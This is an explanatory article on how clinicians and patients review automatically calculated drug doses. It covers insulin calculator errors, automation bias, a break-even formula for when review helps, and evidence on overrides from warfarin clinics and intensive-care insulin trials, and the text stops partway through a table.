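# Human review of automatically calculated drug doses: overrides, review screens and automation bias

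## How software calculates a dose and what a reviewer can change

Automated dose calculation uses software to work out how much of a drug a particular patient should receive. Hospitals and clinics use it for insulin, the blood thinner warfarin, sedatives and some antibiotics, and people with diabetes use it at home several times a day. In most of these settings, a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient looks at the recommended dose, which is the one the software calculates, and accepts, changes or rejects it before the drug is given. Manufacturers and regulators treat this review as a safeguard. However, a reviewer can let a bad dose through or replace a good one with a worse one, so review makes patients safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

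Dose calculators are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some use a formula short enough to work out by hand. Warfarin programs work from the INR (international normalized ratio), a blood test of how slowly blood clots. Other systems use models that learned from the records of thousands of past patients. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, point out that a doctor can follow explicit rules from start to finish, whereas a self-learning system's calculations can be inspected in principle but do not translate into reasons a doctor would recognise. A nurse can therefore check a simple formula by redoing the sum, but can only check a learned model's dose by comparing it with the dose he or she would have chosen without it.

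### From the inputs to the injection

The steps are the same whatever method the software uses. Inputs such as blood test results, body weight or meal size come from a measuring device or the patient's record, or are typed in. The software combines them with the patient's stored settings to calculate a recommended dose. This appears on a review screen, where a person can accept, change or reject it. A pump, syringe or drip then delivers the approved dose.

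An open-loop system requires a person to confirm each dose before delivery, while a closed-loop system delivers the dose without confirmation. Many insulin pumps combine the two. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe systems that adjust background insulin automatically, often while the user sleeps, but rely on the user to start a mealtime dose.

Mealtime insulin is the easiest dose to take apart. Carbohydrate raises blood glucose and insulin lowers it, so a person with type 1 diabetes needs enough insulin to cover the meal and to correct any excess glucose already in the blood. In 2013 and 2014 Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, examined 46 calculator apps and found much the same arithmetic wherever they could obtain the formula. In full it reads:

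**dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active**

The carbohydrate ratio is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the drop in glucose that one unit causes. Insulin still active is what remains from earlier injections, and a calculator that leaves it out will add a new dose on top of insulin that is still working. *AIDCare*, a 2026 description of a prototype diabetes app, gives the same formula but also keeps the result between zero and a set maximum.

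Suppose a person is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL, a target of 110 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin still active. Their carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit, and their correction factor is 45 mg/dL per unit. The meal dose is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units, and the correction dose is (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2 units. Subtracting the active unit leaves 7 units.

Now suppose the user types 90 instead of 60. The meal term becomes 9 and the dose becomes 10 units. The arithmetic is correct, the dose is plausible for a large dinner, and the screen looks normal. But on paper the three extra units would take glucose about 135 mg/dL below a target of 110. Glucose cannot fall below zero, so in practice the result would be hypoglycaemia, the dangerously low blood glucose that is the main harm of too much insulin.

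### Which errors a reviewer could see

A typing error is one of many ways to get the wrong dose. The table shows several others, using the same example. The correct dose is 7 units in every row except the last, where it is lower.

| Fault | Dose on screen | What a reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Meal of 60 g typed as 90 g | 10 units | A look at the entry, with the meal in mind |
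| Glucose left blank and counted as zero | 2.6 units | A screen that shows the blank |
| Active insulin left out | 8 units | Memory of the last injection |
| Correction factor out of date (30, should be 45) | 8 units | Knowledge of the stored settings |
| Reading in mg/dL entered in a calculator set to mmol/L | 83 units | A sense of normal doses |
| Carbohydrate ratio entered upside down (0.1 for 10) | 601 units | A sense of normal doses |
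| Hard exercise planned after the meal | 7 units | A fact the software never asked for |

Absurdly large doses are easy to catch. Few people with diabetes would inject 601 units, and a hard limit, which blocks any dose above a set maximum, would stop it without human help. A soft limit, which is a warning the user can dismiss, would at least draw attention to it. Either limit does little to prevent a dose of 8 units. Two unrelated faults lead to that dose, and its one surplus unit would lower glucose to about 65 mg/dL, just under the 70 mg/dL below which clinicians usually speak of hypoglycaemia. Of the apps that Huckvale and colleagues tested, two capped the dose and two coloured any dose above 20 units. The 10 units from the mistyped meal would not have triggered the colour warning.

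Real apps have had all these faults. Thirteen of the 46 apps counted a missing glucose reading as zero. Thirty-five relied on the user to remember that insulin from the last meal might still be active. American apps expressed ratios as grams per unit and most German apps used the inverse, often without a label. Huckvale and colleagues note that confusing the two forms always overstates the dose. Of the 19 apps with a "calculate" button, 14 left the old dose on the screen after the user changed the inputs, so a user could inject the wrong amount even after checking that every entry was correct.

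Huckvale and colleagues used this catalogue to distinguish input errors from output errors, a distinction that still holds and applies well beyond insulin. Double-checking can catch an input error, because the person who typed the number usually knows what it should be. Output errors, where the inputs are right but the software still produces a wrong dose, mostly need a change to the software. Thirty-one of the 46 apps carried a risk of output errors, but that share is a decade old and should not be taken to describe today's products.

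Stored settings fall somewhere in between. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 account of an app for patients in Iraq, describes software that derives both the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor from the insulin doses the patient enters. One common rule divides 1,800 by the total daily dose to get the correction factor in mg/dL. This gives 45 at 40 units a day, as in the worked example, and 30 at 60 units a day. If a patient's needs fall from 60 units to 40 and the entry is never updated, corrections will be 50% too large at every meal, with no visible sign of the error.

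A reviewer may also know facts that the software has no field for. *A mobile health monitoring-and-treatment system* (2019) lists planned exercise, weight change, new drugs, infection and surgery among the things that alter a patient's need for insulin. Knowing these facts gives the reviewer an advantage over the formula. This is also the best argument for letting people change a dose, since a reviewer who knows only what the software has can at most repeat the calculation.

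Changing a dose can introduce new errors. In late 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, published a case involving a phone app that controls an insulin pump. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app dropped the decimal point whenever a user typed it first. Someone who entered ".2" got 2 units, ten times the intended dose, and ".20" could become 20. The calculator screen and a confirmation screen both showed the larger number, and the pump would deliver it if the user confirmed. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths. Those two injuries don't show how well the confirmation screen worked without a count of the users who noticed the wrong number in time. The iPhone version has also had faults with typed numbers. In May 2025 the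 FDA recorded that the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 unit could become 1. Another recall followed in September because a digit could be duplicated when the user magnified the entry field. It covered 174,013 units in commerce, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025).

Finally, faults can occur after the review. A blocked pump tube or a lost wireless connection can prevent delivery of a correct, confirmed dose, and a review screen that shows only the intended dose will not show the failure.

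### Seeing a dose, changing it, stopping it

Human control over a dose consists of at least three separate powers, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

To check a dose, a reviewer needs to see more than the number. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until they add up to a reason to act. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A screen that shows only "10 units" gives no cue that the meal was entered as 90 g. Many of the apps in Huckvale and colleagues' sample left users to judge the dose without the information they needed. Ten had disclaimers telling users to apply their own judgement before accepting a dose, and only 14 of all 46 showed the formula.

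A dose can be changed by altering the final figure, correcting an input or revising the stored settings, and different people may have permission to do each. In *AIDCare*, the patient confirms the carbohydrate estimate, while the clinic sets and locks the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor. There are good reasons for the lock, but it means that a patient whose blood sugar drops too low after every lunch can inject less each day but cannot correct the ratio that causes the problem. Clinicians correct it when they review weeks of data, which Gaube and colleagues say happens about once a quarter at routine visits.

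Stopping the automation is the least precise way to intervene, and in a closed loop it may be the main one left. The user of an automated pump does not approve each small adjustment but can switch the automation off at any time. Switching it off does not remove insulin already in the body. A person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin also risks ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so somebody has to supply a replacement dose. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. A reviewer who can reject a dose but lacks the time or information to work out another is close to that position.

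The word "override" can mean changing or rejecting the recommended dose, or dismissing a warning. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These figures cover only dismissed warnings, so staff who dismiss nine in ten alerts may still accept nearly every recommended dose. *Learning from Disagreement* also argues that an override is valuable information about what an expert would prefer for that patient. That seems right, but the expert's preference may not lead to the best outcome. Only what happens to the patient afterwards can help show whether the reviewer or the software was closer to right.

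### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The usual formal definition, from research on automated aids by Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (given in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring software). Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, such as injecting the 10 units. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not point it out, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly and no alert appears.

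Carelessness alone does not explain automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Rank and reputation also play a part. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes her system is more accurate than the average specialist. They suggest that overruling it may feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. But even a very sceptical reviewer will accept a bad dose if the stored correction factor is wrong and the screen hides it, so not every bad dose that gets through is evidence of automation bias.

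Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe in a simulated system, and in 8.3% of the scenarios with correct alerts, the students overrode the alert and prescribed a drug the patient should not have had. Outside medicine, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Evidence about benefits offices and courts does not carry over directly to a ward, where the reviewer may know the patient well. Still, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, who then have to oversee them. Where the software is better on average, a reviewer who trusts their own judgement equally in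 every case will make some doses worse.

### When review lowers harm

A little algebra puts the two faults on one scale. Let *p* be the chance that the recommended dose is wrong and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and repairs a wrong dose. Let *f* be the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. *B* is the harm that a repair averts, and *C* is the harm that a spoiled dose does. Repairs happen in a fraction *p* × *d* of all cases and spoiled doses in a fraction (1 − *p*) × *f*, so review lowers expected harm when

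***p* × *d* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C***

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of recommended doses are wrong, and that reviewers fix half of those but introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 doses, they would fix 50 of the 100 wrong ones and introduce errors into 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. That is about four new errors for each one fixed, so review reduces overall harm only if the average fix prevents about four times as much harm as the average new error causes.

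It may well do so. A reviewer who reduces a correct dose of 7 units to 6 leaves the patient with a glucose of around 155 mg/dL, which is somewhat high but easy to correct later. A reviewer who reduces a mistaken 10 units to 7 may prevent a collapse. If reviewers' mistakes are mostly small reductions and the errors they catch are mostly large overdoses, a ratio of four is easy to reach. If they are as likely to change 7 to 10 as 10 to 7, *B* equals *C* and the review does net harm. Telling these situations apart requires knowing the size and direction of the changes, not just the number of overrides.

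*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a comparable rule for checking figures that software has read from invoices and bank statements. The rule favours review when the probability that the output is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. In the dosing example, *r* is about 2.5%, made up of 0.5% from wrong doses that reviewers miss and nearly 2% from right doses that they spoil. Without review, the error rate is 1%. If all errors are equally harmful and review costs nothing, the rule therefore favours leaving the doses alone. It would favour review only if more than about 3.8% of recommended doses were wrong, or if reviewers spoiled fewer than about 1 right dose in 200.

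The formula shows what needs measuring, but some of its terms are hard to measure. Even *p* is difficult when errors are rare. According to the calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same method gives 299 cases for a limit of 1 in 100. Spoiled doses, which were right until someone changed them, are even harder to count because nobody files incident reports about them.

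The formula leaves out several things. Review takes time, and a correct antibiotic dose that waits an hour for a signature may do more harm than a slightly wrong one given at once. Review also takes attention away from other patients. A reviewer may recognise a wrong dose but replace it with another wrong dose, which the formula counts as neither repaired nor spoiled. The reviewer and the software may also make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that in diagnosis, a second reader adds safety only if the two do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A doctor who relies on the same outdated body weight as the software will approve the doses that most need changing, however good that doctor is at catching other errors.

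The value of *d* also varies for the same reviewer. It falls when correcting an error takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task unrelated to medicine and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so required extra effort. *d* also falls as the software improves. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. In the example, if reviewers stay equally alert, cutting the share of wrong doses from 1% to 0.1% raises the required ratio of *B* to *C* from about 4 to about 40. If the long run of good doses also halves their chance of catching a bad one, the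 ratio rises to about 80.

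## Warfarin clinics: accepted doses compared with changed doses

Staff at warfarin clinics can see how well a changed dose worked, which most reviewers who change a dose never learn. Everyone on warfarin has regular INR tests, and the next test shows the effect of the last dose. The target range for most patients is 2 to 3. An INR below that range leaves the patient exposed to clots and strokes, and one above it raises the risk of bleeding. Clinics with dosing software also log the dose it recommended and the dose staff prescribed, so researchers can compare the doses staff accepted with those they changed.

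Newer blood thinners have replaced warfarin for many patients, but doctors still prescribe it after mechanical heart valve surgery. It also remains the main blood thinner in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (2026).

Researchers score the doses in two ways. The hit rate is the share of INR tests that fall within the target range. Time in range, which in this section always refers to INR, is the share of days within it. Researchers calculate it by drawing a straight line between one test and the next. If a patient's INR rises from 1.8 to 2.8 over ten days, the line crosses 2.0 on the second day, and eight of the ten days count as in range.

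### Sweden: three-quarters accepted, one-quarter changed

AuriculA is a Swedish national register that covers about half of the country's warfarin patients. According to *Predictors for INR-control in a well-managed warfarin treatment setting*, clinics' records pass to the register once a day, and when a patient's data meet certain criteria, an algorithm suggests a dose that staff can accept or change. The suggestion is either to keep the weekly dose as it is or to raise or lower it by 5, 10 or 15%. For a patient on 35 mg a week, the largest change is 5.25 mg, slightly more than one day's dose.

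*Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* (2013) compared accepted and changed suggestions for 53,779 patients at 125 centres. Where three earlier INR values were available, accepted suggestions did better than manually changed doses for six of the seven suggestions and equally well for the other. With only two earlier values, both accepted and changed doses did worse. The researchers found some situations in which manual dosing did better, and planned to improve the algorithm for those situations.

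*Anticoagulation treatment in patients with a mechanical heart valve*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, reports the overall hit rates for what is evidently the same comparison. Staff accepted 590,939 suggestions and changed 178,994, or 23%. The next INR was in range after 72% of accepted suggestions and 67% of changed ones. It differed from the target by an average of 0.44 after accepted suggestions and 0.48 after changed ones.

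These differences are small, but there were a lot of doses. If the changes caused the whole five-point gap, they led to a net increase of about 9,000 out-of-range INRs compared with the original suggestions. Staff may have improved thousands of doses and made thousands more worse. The break-even formula from the previous section needs both numbers, but the register gives only the difference between them.

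The hit rate also counts every miss equally, whether the INR is 1.9 or 6, but it still gives some indication of harm. In the thesis, Swedish patients with mechanical valves whose time in range was 70% or less had 2.4 times the bleeding risk of those above 70%. Some of that difference will be because frailer patients are both harder to dose and more likely to bleed.

### New Zealand: cautious doses for patients already too low

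Harper, Harper and Hill (2014), in *An audit of anticoagulant management to assess anticoagulant control*, looked at the direction of the changes as well as their number. They audited three years of treatment for about 3,660 patients at 60 general practices and pharmacies in New Zealand. All the sites used the INR Online program, and two of the three authors are directors of the company behind it.

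The program estimates an optimum dose for each patient, departs from that dose when the INR leaves the target range and returns to it once the INR is back in range. It also adjusts for the patient's sensitivity to warfarin and for how stable the INR has been. The user must answer questions about bleeding, missed tablets, new drugs and hospital admissions before the program calculates a dose. Each answer defaults to "no", so a hurried user can easily skip the questions.

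Staff entered 74,330 INR results and gave a dose other than the recommended one 23.4% of the time, almost exactly the Swedish rate. About half of these overrides changed the dose by 0.5 mg a day or less. Doctors overrode the program more often than pharmacists did and made larger changes.

| | Doctors | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| INR tests | 24,504 | 49,826 |
| Dose differed from the recommended dose | 28.2% | 21.1% |
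| Time in range | 67.4% | 75.1% |
| Time below range | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| Time above range | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests more than a week late | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Hospital admission since last test, where staff gave the recommended dose | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, where staff gave a lower dose | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| The same, where staff gave a higher dose | 1.8% | 3.3% |

Staff disagreed with the program mostly when the INR was low. At an INR of 1.5, they changed up to half of the recommended doses, compared with fewer than a fifth when the INR was in range. They tended to give less than the program recommended. When staff followed the program, the next INR was on average within 0.2 of the target for every starting value between 1.5 and 4. When they overrode it for a patient below the target, the next INR was significantly lower than with the recommended dose. This difference grew as the starting INR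 fell, and it was larger for doctors' patients than for pharmacists'. For patients above the target, overriding made little difference to the next INR.

Harper and colleagues think that doctors underdose because they worry about bleeding. The habit seems to be older than the software. In an earlier audit they cite, patients of general practitioners who used no algorithm spent about a quarter of the time below range. A doctor might reasonably prefer an INR that is slightly low to one that is slightly high, but strokes become more common below an INR of 2 in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots.

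The doctors had poorer results than the pharmacists, although the pharmacists had no previous experience of managing warfarin and had attended a one-day course. The pharmacists worked under a strict protocol to stay close to the program's doses. Harper and colleagues conclude that overriding explains at least part of the difference but that their audit cannot show how much.

The Swedish figures suggest that overriding explains a small share of the 7.7-point gap in time in range between doctors and pharmacists in New Zealand. In Sweden, a changed dose was five percentage points less likely than an accepted one to lead to an in-range INR. The New Zealand doctors overrode seven more doses in every hundred than the pharmacists did, which at the Swedish rate would lower their patients' time in range by about a third of a point. The doctors' changes were larger, so their overrides probably did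 more harm than the average Swedish one. But even if each did four times as much, overriding would explain only about 60% of the gap. Late tests are another likely cause, since a patient who is tested a week late has spent an extra week on a dose that may be wrong.

### Staff change doses in harder patients

Patients whose doses were changed probably differ in other ways from those whose doses were accepted, which would make comparing the two groups unfair. Staff have most reason to change a dose when a patient is ill, unstable or taking a new drug, and these patients are more likely to have an INR outside the target range at the next test, whoever chooses the dose. The comparison would therefore make overriding look worse than it is.

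*Warfarin Dosing Algorithms and the Need for Human Intervention* (Kasner, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed 1,015 participants in a US trial of two warfarin dosing algorithms through their first 28 days on the drug. Clinicians could see each patient's INR but not the dose. If they had a concern that the protocol might not allow for, they had to take it to a medical monitor, who knew the dose and could approve an exception. Since the clinicians didn't know the dose, they can't have been objecting to a number that looked wrong to them. Sixteen percent of participants needed at least one exception. Heart failure roughly doubled the odds, but no other characteristic at the start of treatment predicted an exception, so exceptions were far from confined to one identifiable group of patients.

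In the New Zealand audit, patients were also two to three times as likely to have been in hospital since their last test when staff overrode the program's dose as when they accepted it. The admission came before the dose, so the override can't have caused it. But about 97 in 100 tests with overridden doses had no recorded admission, so recent hospital stays alone can't explain much of the difference in INR.

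A small amount of clustering of changed doses among unstable patients could produce the entire Swedish gap. As an illustration, suppose stable patients have an in-range INR 75% of the time and unstable patients 55% of the time, and staff changes affect neither rate. If 15% of accepted doses and 40% of changed doses go to unstable patients, the hit rates are 72% and 67%, as in the register. The hit rates could be the same even if staff were helping, for example if their changes raised the hit rate by three percentage points in both kinds of patient and 55% of changed doses went to unstable patients.

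None of the main comparisons (AuriculA, the New Zealand audit and the RE-LY analysis described below) assigned overriding at random, and each dealt with this differently. *Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* broke its results down by suggestion and by the number of earlier INR values. This helps because two patients for whom the algorithm suggests a 10% increase have probably had similar INRs lately. It can't adjust for information that staff have but the algorithm doesn't use, such as a course of antibiotics started yesterday.

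Harper and colleagues grouped tests by the INR on the day and left out each new patient's first 28 days of treatment. They also argue that difficult patients could not have produced their result, because a program that works properly should bring even unstable patients close to the target on average, with their results only scattered more widely around it. But their evidence that the program works properly comes from the doses that staff accepted, and nobody knows how it would have done with the patients for whom staff rejected its advice. An average close to the target can also hide large errors in both directions, since INRs of 1.5 and 3.5 average 2.5.

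The direction of the New Zealand errors is harder to explain away. Staff gave less warfarin than recommended to patients whose INR was already low, and the INR stayed low, as the drug's action would predict. Missed tablets are one innocent explanation. If a patient keeps forgetting tablets, a doctor may refuse to raise the dose because the patient could bleed if they started taking every tablet. If the patient keeps forgetting, the next INR is low and the override looks like the cause. This surely happens, but it would have to happen very often to explain a pattern that appeared among both doctors and pharmacists and grew steadily stronger as the INR fell.

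A good hit rate for accepted doses doesn't show that the software would do as well without human review, because staff have already checked each of those doses. If staff reject even some of the program's worst suggestions, the accepted ones will look better than its output as a whole. AuriculA's algorithm also makes no suggestion when a patient's data fail its criteria, so some of the hardest cases may never enter the comparison.

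### RE-LY: comparing clinics instead of doses

Comparing whole clinics avoids part of this problem, because each clinic's results include all its patients, whichever ones the staff single out. *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice* (2012) took this approach with data from RE-LY, a trial that compared warfarin with the newer blood thinner dabigatran. The analysis covered 6,022 patients with atrial fibrillation who took warfarin at 912 centres in 44 countries.

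RE-LY gave its centres a simple dosing rule, which was to leave the dose alone if the INR was in range and otherwise change the weekly dose by 10 to 15%. The researchers counted how often doses agreed with the rule, and called this adherence "intentional or not", but they could not verify whether anyone had used it. A doctor who had never read the rule would still count as following it whenever their usual practice matched it.

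After adjustment for differences between patients, centres and countries, each 10% rise in a centre's algorithm-consistent dosing predicted 6.12% more time in range. It also predicted an 8% lower rate of the composite clinical outcome (strokes, clots elsewhere in the body and major bleeding), with a 95% confidence interval from a 15% reduction to no reduction. Algorithm-consistent dosing accounted for 87% of the variation in time in range between centres and 55% of the variation between countries.

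The effect on time in range looks too large to come from the doses alone. If it did, each dose brought into line with the rule would put about 60% of a testing interval back in range. The Swedish gap between accepted and changed doses was five percentage points. The two measures differ, and a bad dose may take several tests to correct, but a twelvefold difference suggests that centres that followed the rule also did other things well, such as chasing up late tests or asking about missed tablets.

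Good control can also raise a centre's consistency score. Under the rule, the dose stays the same when a test result is in range, and most doctors would leave it alone anyway. Two centres might both do this every time and follow the rule for half of their out-of-range results. If 80% of the first centre's tests are in range, it scores 90% for consistency, while the second, with 50% in range, perhaps because its patients are sicker, scores 75%. The first centre appears to follow the rule more closely, although both respond to test results in the same way.

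*Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (2024) later used the same method. It trained a dosing model on 22,502 patients from three trials, then checked how often centres in a fourth, RE-LY, had prescribed what the model would have recommended. Centres that agreed with the model more often had better results. The model did not exist when those doctors prescribed, so any agreement was unintentional. The result shows that the model resembles good practice, but it does not show what happens when a doctor sees the model's advice and rejects it.

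### What the randomised trials compared

The largest trial of warfarin software randomly assigned 13,219 patients at 32 centres in 13 countries either to dosing by experienced staff or to dosing with the help of one of two commercial programs, PARMA 5 and DAWN AC (Poller, Keown and colleagues, *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage*, 2008). Random assignment spreads difficult patients evenly between the groups, but the trial did not compare accepted doses with changed ones.

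Computer assistance improved time in range at most of the centres. Patients in the computer-assisted group also had fewer clinical events overall, though the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.1). Among the 3,209 patients with clots in the legs or lungs, the computer-assisted group had 37 fewer events, a 24% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001). This subgroup result deserves less weight than the overall result.

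The trial shows that the programs helped centres already experienced with warfarin. But it compared computer-assisted dosing with dosing by unaided staff, and had no group in which patients received every recommended dose unchanged, so it can't show whether staff review made the programs' doses better or worse. A trial could test this by recording every change that staff want to make, then deciding at random whether the patient gets the original or the changed dose.

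Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to dose quality. In an earlier trial with 285 patients, described in Relias Media's *Computers beat out staff*, staff made many of the decisions themselves for the first few weeks because they mistrusted the program. Then they stopped intervening and used only its doses. An average override rate for the whole trial would have understated overrides in the first few weeks and overstated them afterwards.

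Doctors can accept nearly all calculated doses from the start. Al-Metwali, Rivers and colleagues (2019), in *Personalised Warfarin Dosing in Children Post-cardiac Surgery*, tested a dosing model at a hospital in Leicester, England. Twenty-six children already on warfarin spent six months on doses from the model and six months on doses that doctors chose in the usual way, in random order. Doctors reviewed every dose from the model before prescribing it and overrode 22 of 571, or 3.9%. In a separate group of five children starting warfarin, doctors overrode 4 of 212 doses.

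Because the doctors overrode so few doses, the months on the model are nearly a test of the software without human correction. The children's INR was in range at 68.8% of tests with the model and 67.9% with the doctors. Time in range was 85.5% with the model and 80.2% with the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded five children whose treatment had been interrupted, and four of those interruptions happened during the model's months. The doctors may also have dosed more carefully than usual during the study, since only about 54% of tests in the hospital's earlier records were in range. Al-Metwali and colleagues don't report what happened after the 22 overrides, so we can't tell whether the doctors overrode the right doses.

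### AI-WAR: a large improvement with several possible causes

Newer warfarin software learns from patients' histories instead of applying fixed steps. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025), a systematic review, found 14 studies of these systems, covering 122,411 patients, but only three reported data on bleeding, clots or deaths. AI-WAR, a Chinese system that combines a dosing model with a follow-up app, is one of the few with data on both INR control and harm.

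*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 patients at two hospitals in Hunan, most of whom had had heart valve surgery. Half chose to use the system and half chose ordinary care. The researchers then matched 118 patients from each group on age, sex, height, weight, reason for treatment and other illnesses. Median time in range was 81.3% with AI-WAR and 48.7% without it. There were 18 adverse events in the AI-WAR group and 37 in the other. The paper reports these as 9.6% and 19.7%, which would fit groups of 188, but with 118 patients in each group the rates are 15% and 31%.

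A gap of more than 30 points in time in range is too large to dismiss, but it can't be credited to the dosing model alone. People who volunteer for an app that reminds them about blood tests may also be more careful with their tablets, and matching on age and weight doesn't correct for that. The AI-WAR group also had reminders, remote follow-up by the study's doctors and genetic tests for sensitivity to warfarin. The comparison patients found their own doctors after leaving hospital and had none of these, only a fortnightly phone call that offered no treatment advice. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the whole package. They also suggest that more frequent monitoring may have contributed, although the matched groups had almost the same number of INR tests, 1,210 and 1,223.

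Li and colleagues report no override rate. Physicians consulted the recommended dose and then decided what to prescribe. The closest available figure is the model's accuracy, which the researchers defined as the share of its doses within 20% of what the physician prescribed. Of 1,741 doses calculated by the model in the software, 66.6% met that standard, 27.9% were too high and 5.5% were too low. The paper doesn't make clear whether the physicians saw these doses. If they did, they departed from the software's dose by more than 20% about a third of the time, usually downwards, like the doctors in New Zealand.

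This scoring method treats the physician's dose as correct, so on its own it can't show whether the physician's dose or the model's was better. But the researchers also compared the model with 657 records of stable doses, which had worked because the INR stayed in range for 14 days without a dose change. The model's dose was more than 20% too high in 28% of them and too low in only 0.5%. A newer version agreed with 93.2% of the stable doses, but Li and colleagues tested it retrospectively on the patients' records, without using it to guide treatment. If the older model's high doses did appear on the review screen, the physicians who prescribed less were right to override them.

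## Nurses overruling insulin software in intensive care

An intensive care nurse who changes an insulin dose sees the result within hours, while staff who change a warfarin dose may wait weeks. Severe illness and major surgery raise blood glucose even in people without diabetes, so many patients get insulin through a continuous drip into a large vein. Every few hours a nurse tests the patient's blood, then raises, lowers or stops the drip. Steroids and tube feeding raise glucose, and a patient's sensitivity to insulin can change quickly, so a rate that worked in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

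Hypoglycaemia is the main danger. A sedated patient can't complain of feeling shaky or confused, so a fall in glucose may go unnoticed until the next test. Doctors also disagree about how far to lower glucose. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* (Gunst, Mebis and colleagues, 2022) describes three trials in Leuven, Belgium, in which lowering patients' glucose to normal fasting levels (80 to 110 mg/dL in adults) reduced deaths and complications. A later trial at many hospitals found that tight control increased deaths, because more patients had hypoglycaemia. Dosing software is one attempt to achieve tight control without hypoglycaemia.

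### How LOGIC-Insulin works

LOGIC-Insulin is an open-loop program that researchers in Leuven based on their hospital's own guideline. Van Herpe, Mesotten and colleagues describe its two-phase model of the patient in *LOGIC-Insulin Algorithm–Guided Versus Nurse-Directed Blood Glucose Control During Critical Illness*. The first phase relies on the reason for admission, any history of diabetes, body mass index, the severity of the illness, and the patient's glucose and nutrition on arrival. The second phase adds later glucose readings, the insulin already given, current nutrition and steroid treatment. The software adjusts the model after every test and checks every 24 hours how well it has controlled the patient's glucose. It predicts the effect of coming changes as well as reacting to past ones, and it allows for error in the glucose measurement.

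The software then advises an insulin rate, or a dose of sugar solution if glucose is already too low. It also advises when to test next, between one and four hours later. The rate and the interval depend on each other, because a rate that is slightly too high does much less harm in one hour than in four. Visual alarms warn of a test that is due, low glucose or a likely typing error in the nutrition entry. The nurse must confirm the advice or override it, which the trials call "overruling".

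### The LOGIC-2 trial

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of LOGIC-Insulin with 1,550 patients in Leuven, Hasselt and Amsterdam. The researchers randomly assigned 777 patients to the software and 773 to nurses who set the insulin rate themselves under their hospital's written guidelines. Half the patients were in the study for two days or less.

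Patients' glucose was in the target range for a median of 67.0% of the time with the software and 47.1% with nurses alone. Average glucose was 111 mg/dL with the software and 119 without it. Severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a reading below 40 mg/dL, occurred in 7 patients in the software group (0.9%) and 9 in the other (1.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Just under 12% of patients in each group died within 90 days.

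Nurses tested glucose more often in the software group, every 2.3 hours on average instead of every 3.0, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tests and not from better doses. The extra tests also make low readings harder to compare. Readings below 70 mg/dL made up 1.5% of tests with the software and 1.8% without it, but the number of such readings was almost the same (342 and 346), and the share was lower because there were more tests. But frequent testing also finds low readings that would otherwise be missed, so the software may have prevented more hypoglycaemia than these numbers suggest.

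The three hospitals differed in how well their nurses did without the software and in how often they overrode it.

| | Leuven | Hasselt | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose target (mg/dL) | 80–110 | 80–110 | 90–145 |
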